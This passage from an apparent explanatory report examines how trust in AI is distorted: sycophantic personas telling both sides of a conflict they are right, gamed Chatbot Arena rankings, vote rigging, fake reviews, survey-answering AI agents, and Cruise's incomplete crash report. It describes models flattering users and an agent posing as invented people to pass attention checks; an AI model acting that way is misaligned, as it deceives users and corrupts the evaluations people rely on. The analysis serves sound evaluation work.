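Asking the same question from two sides makes quiet agreement easier to detect. Naveed and Fain gave each persona 1,591 conflicts, once from each party's point of view. In 63% of the conflicts, the hard-sycophantic persona told both parties that they were not in the wrong. The soft-sycophantic persona did so in 41%, the baseline in 25% and the objective persona in 19%. Each party would have seen only a plausible verdict in their own favour, so neither would have had much reason to trust the system less.

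## Rigged ratings, unreliable respondents and withheld information

People can also distort trust in a system, or the measurement of that trust, without changing the system. A company can publish only its best score or leave a failure out of its safety record. Outsiders can post fake reviews, and paid survey respondents can use software to answer the questions.

### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed AI models, and vote for one or declare a tie. It opened in 2023 and became the best-known ranking of chatbots. Its operator, LMArena, can't simply rank models by the share of votes they win, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Instead, it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often one will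 beat the other. On the scale that is customary for such ratings,

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 points about 76%. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the method predicts that A will beat C about 76% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly.

The method assumes that the votes behind each score are a fair sample. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million contests and concluded that Chatbot Arena's policies had violated this assumption.

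### Publishing the best of several scores

Chatbot Arena let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. To find out how common this was, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and traced the unnamed models to their makers. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none.

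Choosing the best score inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company submits five identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200. Each copy's score depends partly on who happened to vote, so the copies get 1187, 1194, 1201, 1205 and 1213. The average is 1200, but the company publishes 1213 and withdraws the others. A rival model with a true score of 1208, tested only once, will probably rank lower.

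The inflation grows with the number of copies. If chance typically moves a score by 10 points (its standard deviation) and the errors follow a bell curve, the average effect is as follows:

| Identical copies tested | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

Four times as many votes for each copy would halve these figures. Scoring the chosen copy again using only new votes would remove the inflation, because luck in the first round doesn't carry over to the second. When the versions really differ, the winner may also be somewhat better at pleasing voters, so its lead may not be all luck.

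Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also ran a simulation, but the paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

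The evidence that companies tested many versions is strong, but nobody outside those companies and LMArena can tell how much any of them gained, because the researchers couldn't see the private scores. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had asked LMArena why its own model appeared so rarely.

Companies also gain from the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models whose weights anyone can download received 29.7% between them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from none to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. A company can therefore climb the ranking by learning what the site's visitors ask and like.

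Singh and colleagues propose that LMArena ban the withdrawal of scores, publish a limit on each company's private versions (three at a time, for example), and use the same rules for showing and retiring every company's models. The ban would help most against selection, because a reader who saw all five scores in the example would not be misled by the highest.

### The Llama 4 variant

In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on the leaderboard. The announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". Meta released a different version to the public.

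After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. In these contests, the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). AiNews reports that LMArena also scored the public version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

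In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also said it was changing its own policies to prevent such confusion. Meta answered that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the model's leaderboard name included the word "Experimental", so its text is milder than its headline. But nothing on the leaderboard stated that the score did not apply to the model readers could download.

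Nobody disputes that the scored model and the public one were different, but these facts don't establish whether Meta meant to mislead anyone. A developer who chose Maverick because of the 1417 score would have trusted it too much whatever Meta intended, so the case fits the definition of trust manipulation without proof of intent.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that leaderboards like this one measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences. That is slightly overstated, since visitors can often tell when an answer ignores their question or a program doesn't run. But they rarely check everything, and the experimental Maverick shows how well a model can do when its maker tunes it for their votes.

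### Rigged votes

Voters can also distort a ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated dishonest voting on 25 models and found that it could raise a chosen model's rank. Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until people have voted, but a model's style can still give it away.

A fairly small number of votes can matter when scores are close. Suppose a model has won half of 3,000 contests against equally good opponents. If dishonest voters give it 100 more wins, its share of wins rises to 51.6% and its score by about 11 points. In Singh's experiment, four models fell within a 17-point gap.

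The operator can look for people whose votes differ sharply from everyone else's on the same pairs of models, and discount their votes. Checking only the contests that involve the rising model isn't enough, because the Bradley-Terry model links all the scores, so votes in other contests can also affect that model's rank. The simulation found that rigging was more effective when it included those other contests. The study did not attack the live site, and it is not evidence that any company has rigged its ranking.

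### Fake reviews

Fake reviews can raise a product's average rating. If an AI app has 40 honest reviews averaging 3.2 stars, 20 fake five-star reviews will raise the average to 3.8. A hospital or school that compares products by their ratings would then trust the app more, although it hasn't improved.

In August 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule against rigged reviews. According to the FTC, the rule bans reviews by people who do not exist, including AI-generated reviews, and by people who never used the product. Businesses may not offer rewards on condition that a review is positive, or claim that the reviews on their website represent all those submitted when they have suppressed the bad ones. Company insiders who write reviews must disclose their connection.

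The FTC's Consumer Review Rule took effect on 21 October 2024, and the agency sent the first warning letters under it, to ten unnamed companies, on 22 December 2025. According to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), consumer complaints and information from the companies themselves prompted the letters. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, so a single campaign of fake reviews could be very expensive.

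The first lawsuits and settlements under the rule did not concern AI products. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes cases against the makers of a supplement that supposedly made children taller and against a business that advertised fictitious local repair firms. In October 2026, the FTC sued a company that helps victims of sexual blackmail, alleging that it got employees to write fake reviews and paid outsiders, including rideshare drivers, to do the same.

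In another case that month, the FTC relied on its general power to act against deception instead of the rule. It alleged that a passport service had advertised fabricated reviews, but the complaint did not identify who wrote or bought them, and the rule's ban on fake reviews covers only those who write, create, buy or sell them, as Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) explains.

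The FTC had already used this general power against two AI companies. One was accessiBe, which sells an AI tool meant to make websites accessible to people with disabilities. The FTC alleged in January 2025 that the company had presented articles and reviews as independent opinions without disclosing its ties to the reviewers, and that the tool did not work as advertised. The final order of April 2025 required accessiBe to pay $1 million and barred it from misrepresenting reviewers as independent, according to the FTC. The company settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

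The second case concerned Rytr, an AI writing service. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had used it to produce tens of thousands of reviews that might contain false information, and a 2024 order banned Rytr from offering to generate reviews. On 22 December 2025, the same day as the warning letters, the FTC set the order aside because it had decided that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. Rytr can again offer a tool for generating reviews, though a business that posts fake reviews written by AI still breaks the rule.

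### AI agents that answer surveys

Researchers who measure trust with online surveys usually pay respondents, which gives people a reason to let an AI agent answer for them. Someone who wants a particular result could also have many agents answer the survey.

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that answered surveys as a series of invented people, each with an age, education and income. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. One question told humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

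The agent also gave consistent answers, so a high Cronbach's alpha can't show that the respondents were people. This is a particular problem for trust scales. The agent kept track of its earlier answers and handled reverse-scored items correctly. Its alpha was 0.99 on a scale of how much people enjoy thinking, but only 0.49 on another scale, because it refused to endorse two antisocial statements.

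A modest number of agents could distort a trust score. Suppose a survey has 500 responses on a seven-point scale. The humans average 4, but a tenth of the responses come from agents that answer 6, which raises the overall average to 4.2. With a typical spread of 1.5 points, the margin of error is about 0.13, so the false increase would look real. With 5,000 responses and the same share of agents, the margin of error falls to 0.04 but the distortion is still 0.2.

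An experiment that compares two randomly assigned groups is safer, because agents should be about equally common in both. But Westwood warns that an agent can guess what the researcher hopes to find and give answers that support it, which would create a difference between the groups.

Westwood showed that an agent can pass as a person, but did not show how often this happens. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for agents on seven platforms. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, and discarded the tests that many humans failed or that agents easily passed. The five remaining tests caught every commercial AI agent given simple instructions.

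| Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

Some of these failures are false alarms. If people online fail as often as people in person, and the tests catch every agent, then about 4% of the respondents on Prolific and 40% of those on Mechanical Turk were agents. The true figures could be lower, because a person who looks up answers or pastes text can also fail. The estimates are also rough, because each platform had between 76 and 205 respondents. Prolific's failure rate could not be distinguished from that of the people tested in person.

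Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers excluded the suspected agents, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. Suspect responses can therefore shift an average opinion about AI, although nobody has shown that they also raise trust scores. Some of the suspect responses may have been sincere, since people who use AI to answer surveys presumably have fewer objections to it.

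Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the threat and conflates different risks. The journal that published his paper rejected their reply, and two of the critics have worked for or advised Prolific. Zhang's results partly support them, at least for the better platforms. Humans also commit much of the fraud in surveys. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports research in which apparent bots turned out to be people abroad with little English who wanted the fee.

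The best defence is to combine several tests and change them often. An expert who knew all five of Zhang's tests in advance built an agent that none of them caught, although it did not attempt one of them. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues find this reassuring, and it is for fraud aimed at the fee, but the cost would not deter a company willing to pay for a better trust score.

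Westwood urges researchers to reconsider their reliance on panels that are easy to join. A hospital that surveys its own staff about an AI tool has an easier task because it knows who they are and can check that they have used the tool, but it still can't be sure that they wrote their own answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, though some may have had an innocent reason.

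### What Cruise left out of its crash report

Real people can answer honestly and still mislead if someone has withheld information from them, as happened to the pharmacist whose software hid its skipped checks. Local News Matters' *Cruise fined $500K for filing false report about driverless car* (2024) describes a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A hit-and-run driver struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, but did not detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

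U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* sets out what Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator:

- **The next morning**, Cruise employees described the crash in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but because of technical difficulties the part with the dragging did not play.
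- **That afternoon**, Cruise filed a written report. NHTSA required it to describe what happened after the crash, but it left out the dragging. The same day, employees gave NHTSA a copy of the full video.
- **Ten days after the crash**, Cruise filed another report and did not correct the omission.

The taxi had failed to detect a person under its wheels and had made her situation worse by dragging her. The account that omitted the dragging showed only that a human driver had caused the accident and that the taxi had stopped. Residents, passengers and officials would have good reason to trust the cars less after learning about the dragging.

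California took away Cruise's permit after the incident, and the company temporarily stopped all operations, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in September 2024 for not fully reporting the crash. In November, Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. In return, prosecutors deferred the charge for three years.

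Cruise has therefore admitted the false record and the intent, though no trial established either. In their account, the prosecutors do not allege that anyone interrupted the video on purpose. Cruise also did not hide the dragging completely, since NHTSA had the full video within a day.

Nobody seems to have measured how the omission affected trust. Regulators can guard against such omissions by requiring companies to hand over recordings and vehicle logs with their written summaries, and by checking the summaries against them.

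## How evidence of manipulation should change the judgement of a system

A hospital may have a high trust score for a system and good reason to think that flattery, rigged ratings or a hidden fault helped to produce that score. When the hospital decides what to do about the system, it should give the score less weight the more likely it is that an unreliable system would have received the same one.

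### How much a high score is worth

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system and initially thinks it is as likely to be reliable as unreliable. The hospital then learns that staff elsewhere gave the system a high trust score. It estimates from past products that 80% of reliable systems and 20% of unreliable ones get a high score. Out of 100 systems of each kind, 80 reliable and 20 unreliable ones would score high, so a system with a high score has an 80% chance of being reliable.

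Now suppose the hospital discovers that the supplier tuned the system to flatter its users. Flattery raises the scores of unreliable systems more often, because most reliable ones would have scored high anyway. If 90% of reliable systems and 75% of unreliable ones get a high score when tuned this way, a high score raises the chance that the system is reliable only from 50% to 90/165, or about 55%.

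The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the score = odds before × P(high score if reliable) / P(high score if unreliable)

The fraction is 0.8/0.2 = 4 without the flattery and 0.9/0.75 = 1.2 with it. If the fraction falls to 1, even a high score is no evidence that the system is trustworthy.

Discovering manipulation can also be evidence about a system's reliability. If manipulation is twice as common among unreliable systems, finding it halves the odds of reliability before the hospital looks at the score. Including the score then gives odds of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, a probability of 37.5%. The hospital should now consider the system less likely to be reliable than it did before it had any evidence, even though its users trust it.

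Nobody seems to have measured whether manipulation is more common among unreliable systems. A supplier whose product keeps making mistakes has more to gain from it, and in Jiang's comparison of 17 models, the more capable ones changed their verdicts less often to please the user. But any developer who trains a model on thumbs-up ratings can unintentionally train it to flatter users, and the most successful companies have the most ratings. If manipulation were twice as common among reliable systems, the hospital's answer would be 71%.

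The same arithmetic shows why even a suspicion of manipulation is worth investigating. Suppose manipulation affects 20% of reliable systems and 40% of unreliable ones. Before any investigation, a system with a high score has a 66% chance of being reliable. Finding manipulation lowers that chance to 37.5%, and ruling it out raises it to 84%.

The hospital can also look for evidence that flattery can't affect. Suppose independent pharmacists run an accuracy test that 90% of reliable systems pass, but only 10% of unreliable ones do. A pass multiplies the odds that a system is reliable by 9, from 0.6 to 5.4, so the system that flattered its users has an 84% chance of being reliable. This works only if the test was not manipulated too, for example by training the system on its questions.

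### Four responses

A hospital that finds evidence of manipulation could discount the system's trust score, measure trust again without the manipulation, count the manipulation as a failure in itself, or block the system's release. Each response needs different evidence.

| Response | What the evaluator needs to know |
|---|---|
| Discount the score | How far the manipulation has weakened the link between trust and reliability |
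| Measure again | How to remove the manipulation, and whom to ask afterwards |
| Count it as a failure | That the manipulation happened, and who was responsible |
| Block the release | How likely the system is to be unreliable, and how much harm it would then do |

Discounting the score is the easiest response but the crudest. If a randomised test shows that flattery adds 8 points out of 100, an evaluator might subtract 8 from the score. That corrects the average, but it can't recover differences between systems that flattery has hidden. If flattery has pushed both a good system and a bad one to 6.8 on a 7-point scale, subtracting a point from each leaves them equal.

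An evaluator who finds evidence of manipulation can measure trust again without it, rather than guess how much it changed the score. This is easiest when the manipulation affected the ratings and not the product, because an analyst who can identify fake reviews can delete them. To remove flattery, the developer has to change the system and then survey new users, since existing users' trust may take time to adjust. The developer also has to test accuracy again, because tone and accuracy can change together, as they did in the warmth training. If information about a failure was withheld, the evaluator can tell a random half of respondents about it. The difference in scores between the two groups shows how much trust depended on not knowing about the failure.

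Counting manipulation as a failure needs a justification other than inaccuracy, because a meal planner that flatters people may still have excellent recipes. One justification is that people who trust a system too much stop checking it, so its remaining mistakes do more damage. Another is that a supplier who misled customers about one thing may have misled them about others. An evaluator who has already lowered their estimate of the system's reliability for this second reason shouldn't penalise the system for it again. The evaluator also has to find out who was responsible, since fake five-star reviews could come from the supplier, a reseller or even a rival trying to get the supplier into trouble.

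Whether to block a release depends on the stakes. If releasing a reliable system would do an amount of good B, and releasing an unreliable one would do an amount of harm C, release is worthwhile only if

chance of reliability > C / (B + C)

If a prescription checker's failure would do three times as much harm as its success would do good, the threshold is 75%. A high score without manipulation meets this threshold at 80%, while a manipulated one falls short at 55%. If a recipe app's failure would do as much harm as its success would do good, the threshold is 50%, so the hospital canteen could accept the app at 55% but not at 37.5%. The formula leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence, which is often better than accepting or rejecting the system immediately if a new measurement takes only a week.

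An evaluator should be more willing to block a release when the manipulation has also contaminated the other evidence. OpenAI has promised to let testers' concerns block a launch even when A/B tests look good. This suits cases where those tests use the same ratings that caused the problem. Cruise's omission was more serious in this respect because it affected the safety record itself.

### How an average hides harm

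An organisation that records trust beside safety and compliance may be tempted to average the three. Here is what happens to an unsafe system when manipulation raises its trust score:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Compliance | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trust | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Pass mark of 0.7 for the average | Fails | Passes |
| Minimum of 0.6 for safety | Fails | Fails |

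The system passes although it is no safer than before. With trust at 0.9, safety could drop to 0.3 and the average would still reach 0.7. Giving trust less weight helps only partly. If trust counts for 10% of the total, and safety and compliance for 45% each, the score still rises from 0.69 to 0.72.

A separate minimum for safety solves this problem because no amount of trust can then make up for a safety failure. NIST's Contextual Robustness Index uses a similar rule in its last step, taking the worst of three results. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) avoids a combined score. It rates a system from level 1 to level 4 on each of five dimensions: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. A system reaches a level only if it meets all the criteria for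 that level. Level 3 for performance, for example, requires both systematic tests on the user's actual task and an estimate of uncertainty.

User trust is not one of the five dimensions, so a supplier can't raise its rating just by making users more trusting. But the performance rating measures how well people understand the system's performance, not how good that performance is. A system with terrible but thoroughly documented accuracy could reach level 4, so a hospital would still need to set a minimum accuracy. Steinmetz and colleagues also advise using the model flexibly, since some criteria may be irrelevant to some tasks. This flexibility is sensible, but it lets a supplier argue that a criterion it failed is irrelevant.

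A good system can also miss a minimum through bad luck in testing. If it has a 5% chance of missing each of five minimums this way, it has a 23% chance of missing at least one, assuming the errors are independent. An evaluator can reduce this risk by repeating any test that a system narrowly fails.

Setting a minimum trust score would be a mistake, because the supplier of a system that scored 0.55 would have a reason to make it flatter users to reach 0.6. The score is more useful for showing what to investigate. In the table, trust rose by 0.3 while safety stayed the same, and somebody should find out why before the system is released more widely.

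### Where manipulation begins

All of this requires the evaluator to recognise manipulation. An evaluator could count a method of raising trust as manipulative if it is intended to mislead, if it relies on concealment, or if it would raise trust just as much were the system less reliable. The three tests give different results in some familiar cases.

| Case | Intent to mislead? | Hidden from users? | Works as well for a worse system? |
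|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers halve an alarm's false alarms | No | No | No |
| A model learns to flatter from users' ratings | No | Often | Yes |
| An app openly uses a soothing voice to win trust | No | No | Yes |
| A company leaves a failure out of its safety record | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |

A test of intent would excuse the flattering model, because nobody wanted it to flatter. The test is also hard to apply, since outsiders rarely know what a company's staff intended. Cruise's intent is on record only because the company admitted it. Intent still matters for deciding whom to blame and for predicting what a supplier will do next.

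A test of concealment counts the missing failure and much of the flattery as manipulation, but not the soothing voice, because people who know why an app has that voice may still trust it more. The test is also too broad, because users know nothing about most design decisions. For example, a bank conceals how its fraud detector works so that criminals can't evade it, but customers who trust the detector because it stops fraud have not been misled.

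Trust that doesn't respond to a system's reliability fits the definition of trust manipulation best, and researchers can test for it without knowing anyone's motives. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes the usual method, in which researchers vary the system's trustworthiness and measure whether people's reliance changes, because trust is warranted if trustworthiness causes it. The two-system test for new wording works the same way.

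This test can give the wrong result when the evidence comes from outside the system. Suppose an auditor awards a safety badge only after strict checks. If researchers put the badge on a bad system, people will trust it as much as a good one, which makes the badge look manipulative. But outside the experiment, a bad system would seldom get the badge. The experiment would give the same result for a badge that any company can buy, although only the purchasable badge is manipulative. The evaluator therefore has to ask how easily a bad system could have obtained the same advantage.

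### Influence, approval and manufactured distrust

The insensitivity test also flags pleasant typefaces and polite greetings, and a critic could object that every design influences trust. There may also be no neutral version to compare a design with. Cheng's team found that people read supposedly neutral replies as approval.

The objection is correct, but the probability argument doesn't depend on a neutral design. Suppose a clearer layout raises the share of reliable systems with high scores from 80% to 90%, and the share of unreliable ones from 20% to 22.5%. The ratio is still 4, so a high score still means an 80% chance of reliability. An evaluator needs to worry about a design only if it makes reliable and unreliable systems harder to tell apart, or if two products are being compared and only one has the clearer layout, which gives its score an advantage.

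Users' approval also has value in itself. Someone who talks to a chatbot for company may care more about warmth than accuracy, and some of the isolated people in Noshin's study found flattery helpful even though they recognised it as flattery. An operator can account for this by reporting satisfaction separately from trust and not letting it offset safety. It is harder to know what to do about people who enjoy flattery only because they believe it. An operator could at least distinguish them from other users by asking whether they would still approve if they knew how the system produced its praise.

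Manipulation can also lower trust. Rivals can post one-star reviews, and campaigners can spread false stories about a safe system. In the hospital's original example, a system with a low score has only a 20% chance of being reliable. If a smear campaign gives low scores to 70% of reliable systems and 90% of unreliable ones, that chance rises to 44%, close to the 50% the hospital started with. An evaluator who guarded only against inflated trust would reject good systems on almost no evidence. Accusing a supplier of manipulation can also be a smear, so the accuser should have to produce evidence too.

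### Onora O'Neill on trust and trustworthiness

If trust scores are so easy to distort, perhaps organisations shouldn't try to raise them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a similar argument about hospitals, governments and the press in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later talks. She questioned the popular aim of restoring trust. More trust is an improvement only if it goes to those who deserve it, and people who trust a swindler would be better off trusting less.

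O'Neill also points out that an institution can't produce trust, because other people decide whether to give it. The institution can be competent, honest and reliable, and give people evidence of this that they can judge for themselves. Publishing more information is not enough, since deceptive information can be published too. Her example of good evidence is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. Customers have reason to trust the shop because it has made itself vulnerable to them.

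An AI supplier could give a hospital evidence that its system is reliable by publishing error rates on the kinds of cases the hospital sees, letting outsiders check them, and agreeing to pay for serious mistakes. Agreeing to pay would be expensive if the system were unreliable, so a supplier's willingness to do it is evidence of reliability. Flattery is about equally easy for suppliers of reliable and unreliable systems, so it provides little evidence of reliability.

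One reply is that "trustworthy" can become an empty slogan. Everett and colleagues cite a critic who dismissed the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". They also note that trustworthiness doesn't settle whether to use a system. Even if an AI could teach and grade as well as human teachers, a school might have other reasons to keep its teachers.

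Another reply is that people still have to trust a good system enough to use it. That is a reason to keep measuring trust, but not to set targets for it. If a system passes every test and its operators still distrust it, the hospital has to ask them why to learn whether the tests missed something or the operators haven't seen the evidence.

### The case against calibrating trust

O'Neill's aim of well-placed trust is close to what researchers call calibrated trust. Benk and Sokol argue that even this aim is too narrow for many decisions. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog with a thunderstorm approaching, and an AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. Measures of calibrated trust would count this as a success, because the advice was accurate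 and the hiker was right to believe it.

Benk and Sokol say that calibration requires a known right answer, a stable standard for judging the system and a fixed question. These exist in "small-world" problems, where people can list the options and their possible consequences. In "large-world" problems, people may not know all the options or even what they want. A hiker who followed an AI tool's advice in fog, for example, might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker. Following the advice is only one way to deal with uncertainty, and a study of whether the hiker's trust was appropriate overlooks the others. Benk and Sokol would prefer AI tools that also help people choose a strategy and work out what they are trying to achieve. They call the broader goal "bidirectional alignment" and think the focus on trust hinders it.

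A stable standard matters when judging manipulation, because an AI can change what its users want. If a chatbot persuades someone that they never wanted to make up with a friend, they may think its advice to end the friendship is excellent. Their trust would then match the system's performance, but by a standard that the system had supplied.

A defender of calibration could reply that the hiker trusted the tool for the wrong thing. The tool deserved trust about distance but not about safety in a storm, and Lee and See's idea of specificity already covers this distinction. This reply explains the injury, but not why the hiker didn't consider waiting.

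Benk and Sokol also answer the reply that calibration only needs better mathematics. A framework by Guo and colleagues uses statistical decision theory to measure reliance, but it assumes that the value of each outcome is known. Benk and Sokol therefore think it works only once somebody has decided what the problem is. They concede that their own alternative, judging how well people went about a decision, is difficult too. Few people would call the hiker's choice successful if the hiker ended up with a head injury, however careful the reasoning. Benk and Sokol's proposal is also conceptual and untested, and a manipulative system might defeat it by making people feel that they had thought a problem through.

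Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems and don't claim that trust is irrelevant. Spotting known dangerous drug combinations is fairly well defined, so the hospital can still use the probability argument for its prescription checker. Someone evaluating a career-advice chatbot would first have to decide what "reliable" means.

### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

European law bans some manipulation by AI systems, but the ban is much narrower than the definition of trust manipulation. It is in Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a practice breaks the main rule on manipulation only if it meets four conditions:

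1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

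A second rule bans systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. Companies that break either rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The rule does not require intent or concealment. The European Commission explains that a system may learn manipulative techniques because they "game" its training on human feedback, even if nobody intended it to. The rule can also cover cases where people notice the influence but can't resist it. However, the Commission would not count incidental manipulative behaviour as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm.

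The harm threshold excludes many cases. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is significant depends on its severity, scale and duration and on how vulnerable the people are. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot would break the rule by encouraging people to exercise without rest or water, because someone may have a heart attack. A companion app that uses a humanlike design to keep people engaged would not break the rule if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the overall threshold as high and some of its elements as highly subjective.

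Inflated trust may therefore fall outside Article 5. A higher trust score is a change in attitude, but the rule requires a changed decision and likely harm. The AI system must also use the technique itself, so a company that itself deceives people by buying fake reviews, or by publishing only the best of 27 leaderboard scores, would probably not break this rule.

The pharmacist's software could meet all four conditions if its false message that it has checked a prescription leads her to skip her own check, and patients are likely to receive dangerous combinations of drugs as a result. A recipe app that falsely claimed to have checked which vegetables were in season would be just as dishonest, but it would almost certainly not cause significant harm.

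The European Commission interprets the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the highest fines, but courts could disagree. According to its *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. A 2026 amendment adds two prohibitions to Article 5, but they concern intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains. They apply from 2 December 2026.

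Consumer law covers some of what Article 5 leaves out. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading practices that are likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy, and it does not require significant harm. Even accurate information can break it if the presentation is misleading. An app that sells subscriptions with false claims about its checks could therefore break consumer law without breaking Article 5. But the directive protects only consumers, so a hospital that bought a system because of an inflated trust score might have to rely on its contract. The contract should therefore include a minimum for safety and the hospital's right to run its own tests.
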